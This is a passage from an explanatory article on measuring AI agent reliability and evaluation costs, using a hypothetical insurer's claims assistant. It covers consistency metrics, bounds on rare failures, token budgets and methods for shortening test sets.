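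Clearer instructions were more consistently useful. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state exactly what counted as success, the share solved in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 36% to 38% for Kimi 2.5. Part of the gain may be artificial, because the researchers used the grading scripts to rewrite the tasks, so the agents could see what the grader would check. Still, the results suggest that when the assistant passes a question only some of the time, the insurer should check whether the question is ambiguous before blaming the assistant.

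Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also use a paired test that suits comparisons between versions. It calculates (b − c)² / (b + c), where b is the number of tasks that the agent now solves on every attempt but previously didn't, and c is the number that it no longer solves every time. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If a new version of the claims assistant began passing 15 questions on every attempt but stopped doing so on 30 others, the result would be 225 / 45 = 5.0, which is good evidence of a regression.

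### Other kinds of reliability

Repeating identical questions doesn't test how well the assistant works when customers phrase things differently or a database stops responding. In *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), agents' pass rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the requests included rewording, distracting details and corrections. The study used only 20 tasks, two attempts at each and models that are now old, so the drop may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

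*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a more thorough study from Princeton University, borrows ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. It defines twelve metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task |
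| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in the mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in resources such as cost and time |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats or tool names change |
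| | Wording | The same ratio when instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 or 0) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
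| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, scored 0.25, 0.5 or 1 |

Outcome consistency is closely related to the variance within questions, W, because the average of (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4W. The claims assistant scores 0.76. An agent that fails every task every time would score a perfect 1, so the metric is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does serious damage the other 1% would still score highly.

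They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, which has 165 tasks involving web browsing and files, and on τ-bench's airline tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. They also reworded each task five ways, simulated faults and changed data formats. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved, but outcome consistency stayed low. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled the simulated faults well, but some still had trouble with reworded instructions.

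The study's general pattern is more convincing than any ranking of the models. The study used one scaffold per benchmark. It also used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. With the claims assistant's values for B and W, five attempts at each of 26 tasks would give a standard error of 6.6 points, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

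The insurer could afford something similar. Five ordinary runs, five with reworded questions, one with faults and one with changed data formats would make 12 full runs, which would cost $2,880 with automatic grading. This would make sense for major changes to the assistant rather than twice a week.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft involving the nonprofit MLCommons, adopts many of these measures for banks and similar firms. The draft calls for more runs where results vary or mistakes are costly, and for minimum acceptable results to be set before testing starts. An agent that failed a safety minimum could not make up for it with a high average. Setting the minimums in advance prevents a team from looking at the results and then choosing a standard its agent meets.

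### Rare failures

Some mistakes are serious enough that the insurer wants to know they almost never happen, such as the assistant approving a claim on its own. A test with no such failures doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

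**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

After 400 clean attempts, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.75%, or one in 133.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean attempts needed | Cost at $0.60 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $180 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $1,800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $180,000 |

A safe system can fail this test by bad luck. An assistant with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, ten times better than a target of one in 1,000, still has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 attempts. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the insurer would have needed about 4,700 attempts to support the same claim.

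The attempts also have to be independent, so the insurer can't reach 3,000 by asking 600 questions five times each. If one message in 500 contains a phrase that always triggers the mistake, there is about a 30% chance that none of the 600 questions includes it, and repeating them wouldn't help. The insurer needs 3,000 different messages. Writing them to its usual standard would cost far more than $1,800, but it could take them from its logs. The messages wouldn't need reference answers, since a program can check whether the assistant approved a claim.

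If only a model judge can detect the failure, the number of attempts needed also depends on how often the judge misses it. The insurer's judge catches only 60% of bad replies. If it caught this failure at the same rate, the insurer would need 5,000 attempts without a reported failure instead of 3,000.

For the most dangerous failures, testing alone soon becomes impractical. Rabanser and colleagues cite a safety standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. Demonstrating that level would cost the insurer $180,000, and again after any change that might affect the result. It is much cheaper to deny the assistant access to the function that approves claims and then test that the restriction works. Hsu and colleagues likewise recommend that the platforms on which firms build their agents make forbidden actions unavailable instead of relying on a written policy.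 But the insurer can't prevent wrong explanations of coverage this way, because explaining coverage is the assistant's job.

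## Why is the same test run again and again, and what does each run cost?

A team repeats each question to average out chance. It also has to run the whole test again, which is called re-evaluation, whenever the system or something it depends on has changed and the old score may no longer apply. With 100 evaluations a year and five attempts at each question, the claims assistant answers every question 500 times a year. The insurer's cost depends on how often it tests and on the price of one attempt, which varies enormously between systems.

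### What makes an old score unreliable

Most changes come from the team itself. Developers reword the instructions, add a tool, replace a policy document or switch to a newer model, and any of these changes can affect answers that seem unrelated to it. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, write that one development cycle may involve dozens of benchmark runs, because a team tests after each change to the prompt, scaffold or model and must also test every system it wants to compare with its own.

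Other changes come from suppliers. A supplier may retire a model, forcing customers to switch, or change it without telling them, as Together AI did with DeepSeek R1. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to several hosting companies, may by default deliver differently quantized versions of a model under one name. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, which can change its answers. A team can't see such a change in its own records, so it has to rerun its test from time to time even when it has changed nothing itself.

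Companies that train models have even more versions to test. The research group EleutherAI released 154 snapshots of each of its 16 Pythia models, 2,464 in total, so that others could study how abilities develop during training. Perlitz and colleagues, quoted by Hugging Face, say that testing so many snapshots may cost more than the training did.

### Improvements that make things worse

The full results of Commey's experiment with prompts show why a team has to test even changes that look harmless. Commey tested the two small models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, on three kinds of task. The extraction task was to pull details such as an invoice number out of a text and return them in JSON, a format that other programs can read. The document task was to answer from a supplied text and cite it. The third task was to follow instructions, such as writing an exact number of bullet points.

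Commey tried five versions of the instructions, for 900 attempts in all. An answer passed only if it met every automatic check. The table gives the number of passes out of 30.

| Model and task | Minimal instructions | With a short reminder to follow instructions | With generic rules added to the request | Full rewrite | General guidance that protects the task's format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
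| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, documents | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, documents | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The generic rules cut Qwen's passes on documents from 26 to 9 but raised its passes on extraction from 4 to 22. Its total over the three tasks fell only from 50 to 48 out of 90, so a team that looked only at the overall score would have missed both changes.

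The last version included explicit instructions to keep to the required format and the supplied sources, which should have prevented this kind of damage. Qwen's document score still fell from 26 to 21, and Llama's from 19 to 16.

Those smaller drops could be chance, since each model answered each question only once and many of the questions came from templates. Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be chance. But the checks covered only citation marks and expected words, so some of the failed answers may have been true. The big gains in extraction also call for some caution, because the minimal instructions were a weak starting point. Models given those instructions often wrapped the data in extra text, which broke the required format.

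A single run of 30 questions can reveal a collapse like Qwen's, and a team can afford to do one after every change. Commey suggests keeping 50 to 200 questions for this. The insurer uses 400 questions and five attempts because it also wants to detect drops of about three points.

### Recent prices

Ye and colleagues gave seven models three attempts at each of 161 office tasks, such as sorting email or coordinating several services. They reported that one attempt cost between $0.05 and $0.63.

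| Model | Cost per attempt | Tokens per attempt | Tasks solved all three times | Cost per task solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.63 | 114,000 | 70.8% | $2.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.54 | 183,000 | 60.2% | $2.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.51 | 227,000 | 55.9% | $2.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.47 | 142,000 | 68.3% | $2.06 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | $0.11 | 89,000 | 57.1% | $0.58 |
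| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.07 | 237,000 | 42.2% | $0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.05 | 82,000 | 48.4% | $0.31 |

The last column divides the cost of three attempts by the share of tasks that the model solved every time:

**cost per dependable success = 3 × cost per attempt / share solved all three times**

This measure includes the cost of a model's failed attempts as well as its successful ones. GLM 5 Turbo solves almost as many tasks dependably as GPT-5.4 at about a fifth of the price. But the measure doesn't include the damage a failure causes, so an insurer might still prefer Claude Opus 4.6.

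At these prices, three attempts at all 161 tasks cost about $24 with the cheapest model and $304 with the most expensive. Programming benchmarks cost more. Shi and colleagues collected figures in June 2026 from the OpenHands Index, a public ranking that records what it costs to run different models in the same coding agent. These are the prices of one full run, with a single attempt at each task:

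| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $1,453 | $641 | $2,270 |
| GAIA | 165 | $122 | $297 | $1,305 |
| SWT-bench | 500 | $460 | $810 | $735 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $760 | $935 | $715 |
| Commit0 | 54 | $300 | $64 | $674 |

With Claude 5, an attempt costs about $1.43 on SWE-bench Verified, $4.39 on SWE-bench Multimodal and $12.48 on Commit0. One run of all five benchmarks costs $5,699. A team that ran them 24 times while developing an agent, attempting each question only once per run, would spend almost $137,000.

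HAL's prices are from 2025. Its 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. A full run cost an average of $13 on the cheapest benchmark, a set of scientific data-analysis tasks, and over $450 on the most expensive, Online Mind2Web, which has 300 web-browsing tasks. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, because they estimated it would cost about $20,000.

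The $40,000 covers a single attempt at each task. Hugging Face calculates that eight attempts, enough to measure consistency, would raise the total to about $320,000.

Some benchmarks also need a lot of computing besides running the model. In MLE-Bench, an OpenAI test, an agent trains machine-learning systems for 75 past competitions, with 24 hours on a graphics chip for each. That adds up to 1,800 hours of chip time, which Hugging Face prices at $2,700. With the fees for the o1-preview model, one attempt at every competition costs about $5,500.

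### Why the prices differ so much

The cost of one attempt, r in the formula for the yearly cost, has several parts:

**r = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + tools and computing**

Token prices alone can differ between models by a factor of more than 100. In September 2025, a million output tokens cost $75 with Claude Opus 4.1, $10 with GPT-5 and $0.40 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Because of such price differences, DeepSeek V3.2 cost a ninth as much as Claude Opus 4.6 in the tests by Ye and colleagues, even though it used twice as many tokens.

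Doubling an agent's **number of steps** can nearly quadruple its input, because the model usually rereads the whole record of its work at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, an agent that takes 10 steps reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens, while one that takes 20 steps reads 210,000. Caching discounts reduce the effect on cost, but input still makes up most of the tokens. Ye and colleagues' full evaluation used about 2.3 billion input tokens and 79 million output tokens.

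Models also differ in how many steps they need for a particular kind of work. In the OpenHands figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most expensive of the three models on SWE-bench Verified but the cheapest on SWE-bench Multimodal. A team therefore can't predict its bill from a price list, or even from another team's bill for a different test, so it has to try a few of its own questions first.

The scaffold also affects the cost. Hugging Face reports that in a $22,000 comparison by Exgentic, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold across agent set-ups. Kapoor and colleagues compared specialised scaffolds with a general-purpose one on three benchmarks. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons but usually less accurate.

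Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning text they generate before acting. Ye and colleagues tested three levels with two models. Going from low to high effort multiplied GPT-5.4's output tokens by 2.3 and raised the share of tasks it solved all three times from 57.8% to 60.2%, a difference of about four tasks. Medium effort did slightly better than high, at 61.5%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same change multiplied output tokens by 2.6 and raised the share from 32.3% to 55.9%, with nearly all of the gain between medium and high. The insurer would have to test the setting on its own assistant to know which pattern to expect.

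### More money, similar scores

Kapoor and colleagues found several cases in which the more expensive agent was no better. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577 and solved 40% of the tasks, while GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and solved 42%. The benchmark has 300 tasks, so a two-point difference could easily be chance.

Hugging Face cites a starker contrast in HAL's results on GAIA. One agent, using OpenAI's o3, cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while another cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%.

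Pairs like these are extreme cases, and the Online Mind2Web agents differ in both model and scaffold, so they don't show whether the model or the scaffold caused the wasted spending. HAL's broader results are more convincing. The most expensive run was among the best choices for its price on only one of the nine benchmarks, and more reasoning effort left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons. But accuracy tended to rise with the number of tokens on six of the nine benchmarks. Using more tokens often helps, while paying more for each token raises scores less reliably.

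Sometimes an agent uses many tokens because it is struggling. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of chip-layout design from November, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) similarly reports that when agents investigated cyberattacks, extra money often went to more database searches after the agent had already missed the crucial evidence. Larger budgets did raise the success rate of agents that carry out attacks.

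### When a low budget hides what a model can do

Evaluators usually limit the tokens an agent may use on each attempt, partly to keep costs predictable. If the limit is too low, the agent may run out of tokens before it finishes, and the harness records a failure that is weak evidence of the agent's ability.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this effect on its own cybersecurity tasks. In most of them, an agent must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model broke into one simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

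The token limit also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. It was roughly two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in task length was about 60% steeper with the higher limit.

Such large budgets are less expensive than they sound. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports an average cost of around $10 per attempt with the 50-million limit, and a maximum below $60. Most of the expense comes from running many tasks several times. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model.

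Returns also diminish. Each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each gain cost twice as much as the one before. AISI and the security company Irregular therefore also looked at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the limit is so low that almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

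McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether the same holds outside cybersecurity. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on up to 100 questions from each of five benchmarks, and compared the usual limits with much higher ones.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Higher limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
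| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. Tokens may still matter in programming, where the gains were small but the usual limits were already high. AISI's mid-2026 post reports a rise of about 25% on the same two programming benchmarks when the limit went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, possibly because a model can't check medical advice by running it, as it can with code.

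The scoring in this study was also generous. A model could submit several answers in a row, and a task counted as solved if any of them was right. In half of the attempts, the model also received feedback on whether each submission was correct. McFadyen and colleagues found that counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. The insurer's customers get only one reply, so this scoring would make the assistant look better than it is.

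Hitting the limit doesn't prove that a model needed more tokens, either. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the cybersecurity tasks it failed, but doubling the limit made almost no difference.

AISI wants to know the most a model could do for someone with plenty of money, because the danger depends on that maximum. The insurer wants to know what its customers will get, so it should test the assistant with the live product's token limit and raise the limit only if it would pay for the extra tokens in every real conversation.

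### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

Token prices can drop quickly. By September 2025, o3 cost 80% less than when OpenAI released it. But after such a cut, a run that uses five times as many tokens costs as much as it did before, and agents now take on work that needs far more tokens. HAL's attempts averaged about 115,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra used almost 100 times as many on each chip-layout task in *AnalogLayoutWorld*.

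McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved tasks with fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks. So a team that kept its questions and standards fixed could expect to pay less over time. In practice, teams replace questions that have become too easy, increase the reasoning effort and switch to the newest model at its launch price. Cheaper tokens also don't reduce the cost of writing questions or having people check the grades.

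As agents take on longer tasks, it becomes less certain that they will remain cheaper than people. If a task that takes a person ten times as long as another also costs an agent ten times as much, the agent's price per hour of human work stays the same. If the agent's cost grows faster than that, the newest agents will be able to do long tasks only at prices that few customers would pay, and a chart of the longest task AI can complete will overstate what is practical.

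Cost curves that METR published in 2025 with its tests of GPT-5 suggest faster growth. They imply a price of about $13 per hour of human work for tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and about $120 per hour for two-hour tasks. The higher price is roughly what a software engineer costs, but the model failed the two-hour tasks half the time. The evidence is limited because the curves cover few models and some of the prices may have been estimates.

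AISI's figures from 2026 are more reassuring. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens that any agent needed rose with human working time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0:

**tokens needed ∝ (human time)^0.7 to (human time)^1.0**

By this formula, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs between five and ten times as many tokens, so the price per hour would stay level or fall. But AISI counted only the cheapest successful attempt at each task, while a real user also pays for the failures. AISI also roughly estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A working week is only about 40 times as long as an hour, so these estimates imply that token use grows much faster than the formula predicts. Until AISI publishes the full analysis, the formula is weak evidence that long tasks will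 stay affordable.

Adding longer tasks to a test set makes each attempt more expensive, even if the number of questions stays the same. For evaluation, that increase matters more than the exact power.

### The yearly bill for the claims assistant

A full run of the insurer's test costs $240 with automatic grading. An evaluation with five attempts at each question therefore costs $1,200, and 100 evaluations a year cost $120,000. The table shows one possible breakdown of those 100 evaluations. All figures are illustrative.

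| Reason for the evaluation | Times a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the assistant's instructions | 60 | $72,000 |
| Changes to its tools or the policy documents | 20 | $24,000 |
| Monthly checks for unannounced changes by the supplier | 12 | $14,400 |
| Trials of other models | 8 | $9,600 |
| **Total** | **100** | **$120,000** |

This is more than the $100,000 the insurer spends on writing and checking its questions in the first year. The total applies only if the insurer can compare each new version with saved results from the old one. If the supplier may have changed the model in the meantime, the insurer has to run both versions side by side, and doing that every time would double the bill to $240,000. Having specialists label 200 replies once a month would add $12,000.

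The total depends heavily on the price per attempt, here $0.50. At $0.05, the price of Gemini 3 Flash in Ye and colleagues' tests, the insurer would pay $30,000 a year, two thirds of it for grading. At $4.39, the price of Claude 5 on SWE-bench Multimodal, it would pay $898,000.

The savings from a price cut could also disappear without anyone deciding to spend more on testing. If the supplier halved its prices, the yearly bill would fall to $70,000. But if the developers then let the assistant take twice as many steps to look up policies and check its answers, the input would nearly quadruple. An attempt could then cost about $1.00 even at the lower prices, and the same 100 evaluations would cost $220,000.

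## How far can the bill be cut without losing the answer?

The insurer's $120,000 a year pays for 200,000 attempts at the same 400 questions. The insurer could predict many of the results, since the assistant passes 272 of those questions every time. Researchers have found several ways to use this predictability to shorten a test. Most of them assume that the next version will pass and fail much the same questions as earlier ones, and that assumption fails when a version regresses.

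### Early savings on large benchmarks

In 2022, Stanford University released HELM, a collection of 42 tests for language models. Running 30 models through it cost roughly $100,000 in fees and computing. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues later found that HELM could have ranked the models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less computing. Another project, tinyBenchmarks, used 100 of the 14,000 questions in the academic test MMLU to estimate the full score with an error of about 2%.

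Savings of this size were possible because the benchmarks were so large. Chance error depends much more on how many questions a team asks than on what share of the test they make up. Asking only 100 questions cuts the bill 140-fold for a test of 14,000, but only fourfold for the insurer's test of 400.

Small subsets are also better at separating good models from bad ones than at separating similar ones. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, took the published results of hundreds of models and checked how often a subset picked the same winner between two models as the full benchmark. They called a comparison reliable if the two agreed at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no selection method could reliably rank models 3.5 points apart. For models two points apart, 10 questions gave the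 right order at most 65% of the time, while 500 gave it more than 90% of the time, even when chosen at random. Telling similar models apart often took about 250 questions, and at that size random selection did about as well as the elaborate methods.

### Four shortcuts on Meta's analytics agent

A product team compares similar versions of one system, so studies of unrelated models are only a rough guide. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an agent at Meta that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Meta's analysts wrote 519 test questions, and a full run takes about three hours.

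The study by She and Lin used the results of 574 runs, made over 52 days while developers changed the agent's models, instructions and tools. It used the 287 runs from the first 28 days to prepare each shortcut and the 287 later runs to test it. Splitting the runs by date matches the position of a real team, which has to choose its questions before it knows how later versions will behave. For each later run, She and Lin compared the score that a shortcut would have given with the score from the complete run.

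**A random subset** is the simplest shortcut. The team draws k of the N questions at random and reports their pass rate. This requires no past results, because a random draw doesn't systematically favour easy or hard questions. If the full run's pass rate is p, the standard error of the subset's score, measured against that full run, is:

**√(p(1 − p) × (1/k − 1/N))**

With a pass rate of 80%, running 200 of 519 questions gives a standard error of 2.2 points. That corresponds to an average error of about 1.8 points, close to the 1.79 points that She and Lin measured.

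**A subset spread over difficulty** removes some of the luck, since a random draw may happen to include too many easy questions. She and Lin estimated difficulty with item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing. Its one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, gives the probability of a pass as:

**P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))**

Here θ is the ability of the version under test and β is the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The probability is 88% if ability is two units higher than difficulty and 12% if it is two units lower. Software finds the values of θ and β that best fit the past results.

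She and Lin sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into 200 groups of nearly equal size and took the middle question from each. This works as long as questions that were hard for past versions remain hard for the next one. When every past run covers every question, sorting by difficulty (β) gives the same order as sorting by past pass rate, so a team can build such a subset in a spreadsheet.

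The model can also fill in the missing results. It estimates θ from the questions the agent answered, then predicts the probability of a pass on each of the others:

**estimated score = (passes on questions asked + predicted passes on the rest) / N**

Suppose the claims assistant passes 120 of 150 questions, and the model predicts an average pass rate of 79% on the other 250. The estimated pass rate for all 400 is (120 + 197.5) / 400, or 79.4%. For She and Lin, combining such predictions with the subset's own score lowered the average error with 200 questions only slightly, from 1.43 points to 1.40.

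**Adaptive testing** chooses the questions during the run. The harness starts with an average value for θ, updates it after each answer and then picks the question whose result would add the most information. In the one-parameter model, the information from a question is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a pass. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to 0.09 when p is 90%, because a predictable result adds little information. The chosen questions aren't representative, so the harness has to use the formula above to estimate the full score.

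With few questions, the one-parameter model did worse than random selection. With 50 questions, its average error was 6.5 points, against 4.4 for a random subset. A single ability score can't describe an agent that has improved at one kind of request and got worse at another. She and Lin also tried a model that gives each version of the agent several ability scores and estimates how strongly each question depends on each ability. This model had a smaller error than a random subset at every size they tested.

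Teams should report the estimated pass rate from such a model rather than the ability estimates. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, points out that two systems with equal pass rates can receive different ability estimates if they fail different questions.

**Reusing stable results** means running only the questions whose results have recently varied. If a question had the same result, pass or fail, in nearly every run over the previous week, the harness copies that result. The table compares all of these methods at about 200 questions. The rank correlation is 1 if a method puts the runs in the same order as the full test and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

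| Method | Average error, in points | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 1.79 | 0.957 |
| Subset spread over difficulty | 1.40 | 0.972 |
| Adaptive testing, one ability | 1.37 | 0.972 |
| Adaptive testing, several abilities | 1.03 | 0.982 |
| Reuse of stable results | 4.62 | 0.963 |

Reusing results gave by far the largest error. At this setting, the harness counts a question that passes 85% of the time as one that always passes, and many such small errors can add up. Even when it reused only results that hadn't changed during the week, it had to run 82% of the questions and was off by 0.81 points. Running a random 77% of the questions gave a smaller error, 0.69 points. Reusing results preserved the order of the runs much better than their scores, probably because the copied results shift every version's score by a similar amount.

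### How good is the shorter test?

Most of the saving comes from asking fewer questions, however the team picks them. A random subset would need about 260 questions to match the 1.40-point error of the difficulty-spread subset, so a team picking at random could still skip half the test. It would need about 330 to match the best adaptive method. Some sophisticated methods did worse than random selection. When She and Lin grouped questions by their past pass-fail patterns and took one from each group, the error with 200 questions was more than two points.

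These errors are relative to the full test's score, which has a chance error of its own. If an agent passes 80% of 519 questions in one run, that score has a standard error of about 1.8 points as an estimate of its pass rate on such questions in general. If the two errors are independent, the difficulty-spread subset's score has a standard error of about 2.5 points as an estimate of that general pass rate. A shortcut can also appear accurate while reproducing the full test's faults, such as a wrong reference answer.

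She and Lin didn't test whether the shortcuts catch regressions, but they list this as future work. A small average error over 287 runs doesn't show that they do, because most changes to a mature agent do little damage and the important runs are the few with harmful changes. If a change breaks only three of the 519 questions, a random subset of 200 has a 23% chance of containing none of them.

Meta's team chose the difficulty-spread subset for everyday use, although adaptive testing was more accurate. Its evaluation system runs many questions at once, but in an adaptive test the next question depends on earlier answers. A fixed subset also lets developers compare two versions question by question. They can choose a subset of 100, 200, 300 or 400 questions, depending on how much precision they need.

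The subset proved fairly durable. She and Lin applied it unchanged to 299 runs of five other families of agents, with different tools and models. With 200 questions, its average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random selection. A subset based on 14 runs from one day was nearly as accurate as one based on four weeks of data. They think this may be because the agent was mature and changed little from day to day. They advise choosing the questions again after a major change, and occasionally running the full test to see how far off the subset's estimate is.

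### Ranking agents and deciding between two

A public leaderboard mainly needs to rank agents correctly. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes testing new agents only on tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. As in adaptive testing, the reasoning is that tasks nearly every agent passes or fails do little to separate agents. On seven benchmarks, this filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the rank correlation with the full test stayed between 0.90 and 0.99.

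Estimates of the agents' actual scores deteriorated more than their rankings. When an agent used a scaffold missing from the earlier data, the best methods explained 65% of the variation in scores, down from 90%, while their rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. An individual random subset of the same size could do worse than the average for such subsets suggested. For Online Mind2Web, the web-browsing benchmark, the rank correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 depending on which tasks were drawn.

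The filter requires complete results from at least five to ten agents, and about 15 for stable choices. It fails if too few tasks have medium difficulty, as on the science benchmark SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks qualified. A sudden jump in agents' ability can also make the selection outdated, because agents then pass most of the chosen tasks.

The filter would be a mistake for the insurer. It would remove all 272 questions that the assistant always passes, and those are the questions where a harmful change can lower the pass rate most.

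Even when the rank correlation is high, some pairs of agents can be in the wrong order. In the hardest of Ndzomga's tests, about one pair in ten was, and pairs with similar scores are the easiest to reverse. That is tolerable for a leaderboard, but a team comparing successive versions of one product is nearly always comparing versions with similar scores.

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, used published results to replay comparisons between two agents as if the evaluator had seen only some of the tasks. The evaluator could decide that the first agent was better, decide that it wasn't, or leave the question open. Huang counted a share of the tasks as sufficient if wrong answers in each direction stayed at or below 5%, the tasks covered every major group, and no more than a quarter of the comparisons remained open.

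| Benchmark | Share of tasks needed to decide which agent is better |
|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 15% |
| τ-bench | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Still insufficient at 95% |

These figures apply when any difference between agents matters, even a single task. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller share of the tasks was enough when one agent had to win by at least five or ten points. The requirement to cover every group also matters, because a short test could otherwise draw all its tasks from one software project, and the agent that does best there may lose on the others.

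*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortened tests and finds no reduction that is safe for every benchmark. It recommends leaving a comparison undecided when the remaining questions can't separate the two systems. It also describes methods that run the questions in stages and stop once the result is clear. These methods save a lot when one system is much better but little when the two are close. They need a statistical rule designed for repeated checks, because a team that checks the results after every batch and stops at the first significant difference will too often find a difference that isn't real.

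### Stopping an attempt early

All of these methods leave the price of each attempt unchanged. EarlyEval, developed by Shi and colleagues, reduces it by ending an attempt once the result is predictable. In one of their examples, an agent took 45 steps to fix a bug in how a program wrote file paths. It made its only change to the program at step 23 and spent the remaining steps on further tests. Ending the attempt at step 23 would have recorded the same success in about half the steps.

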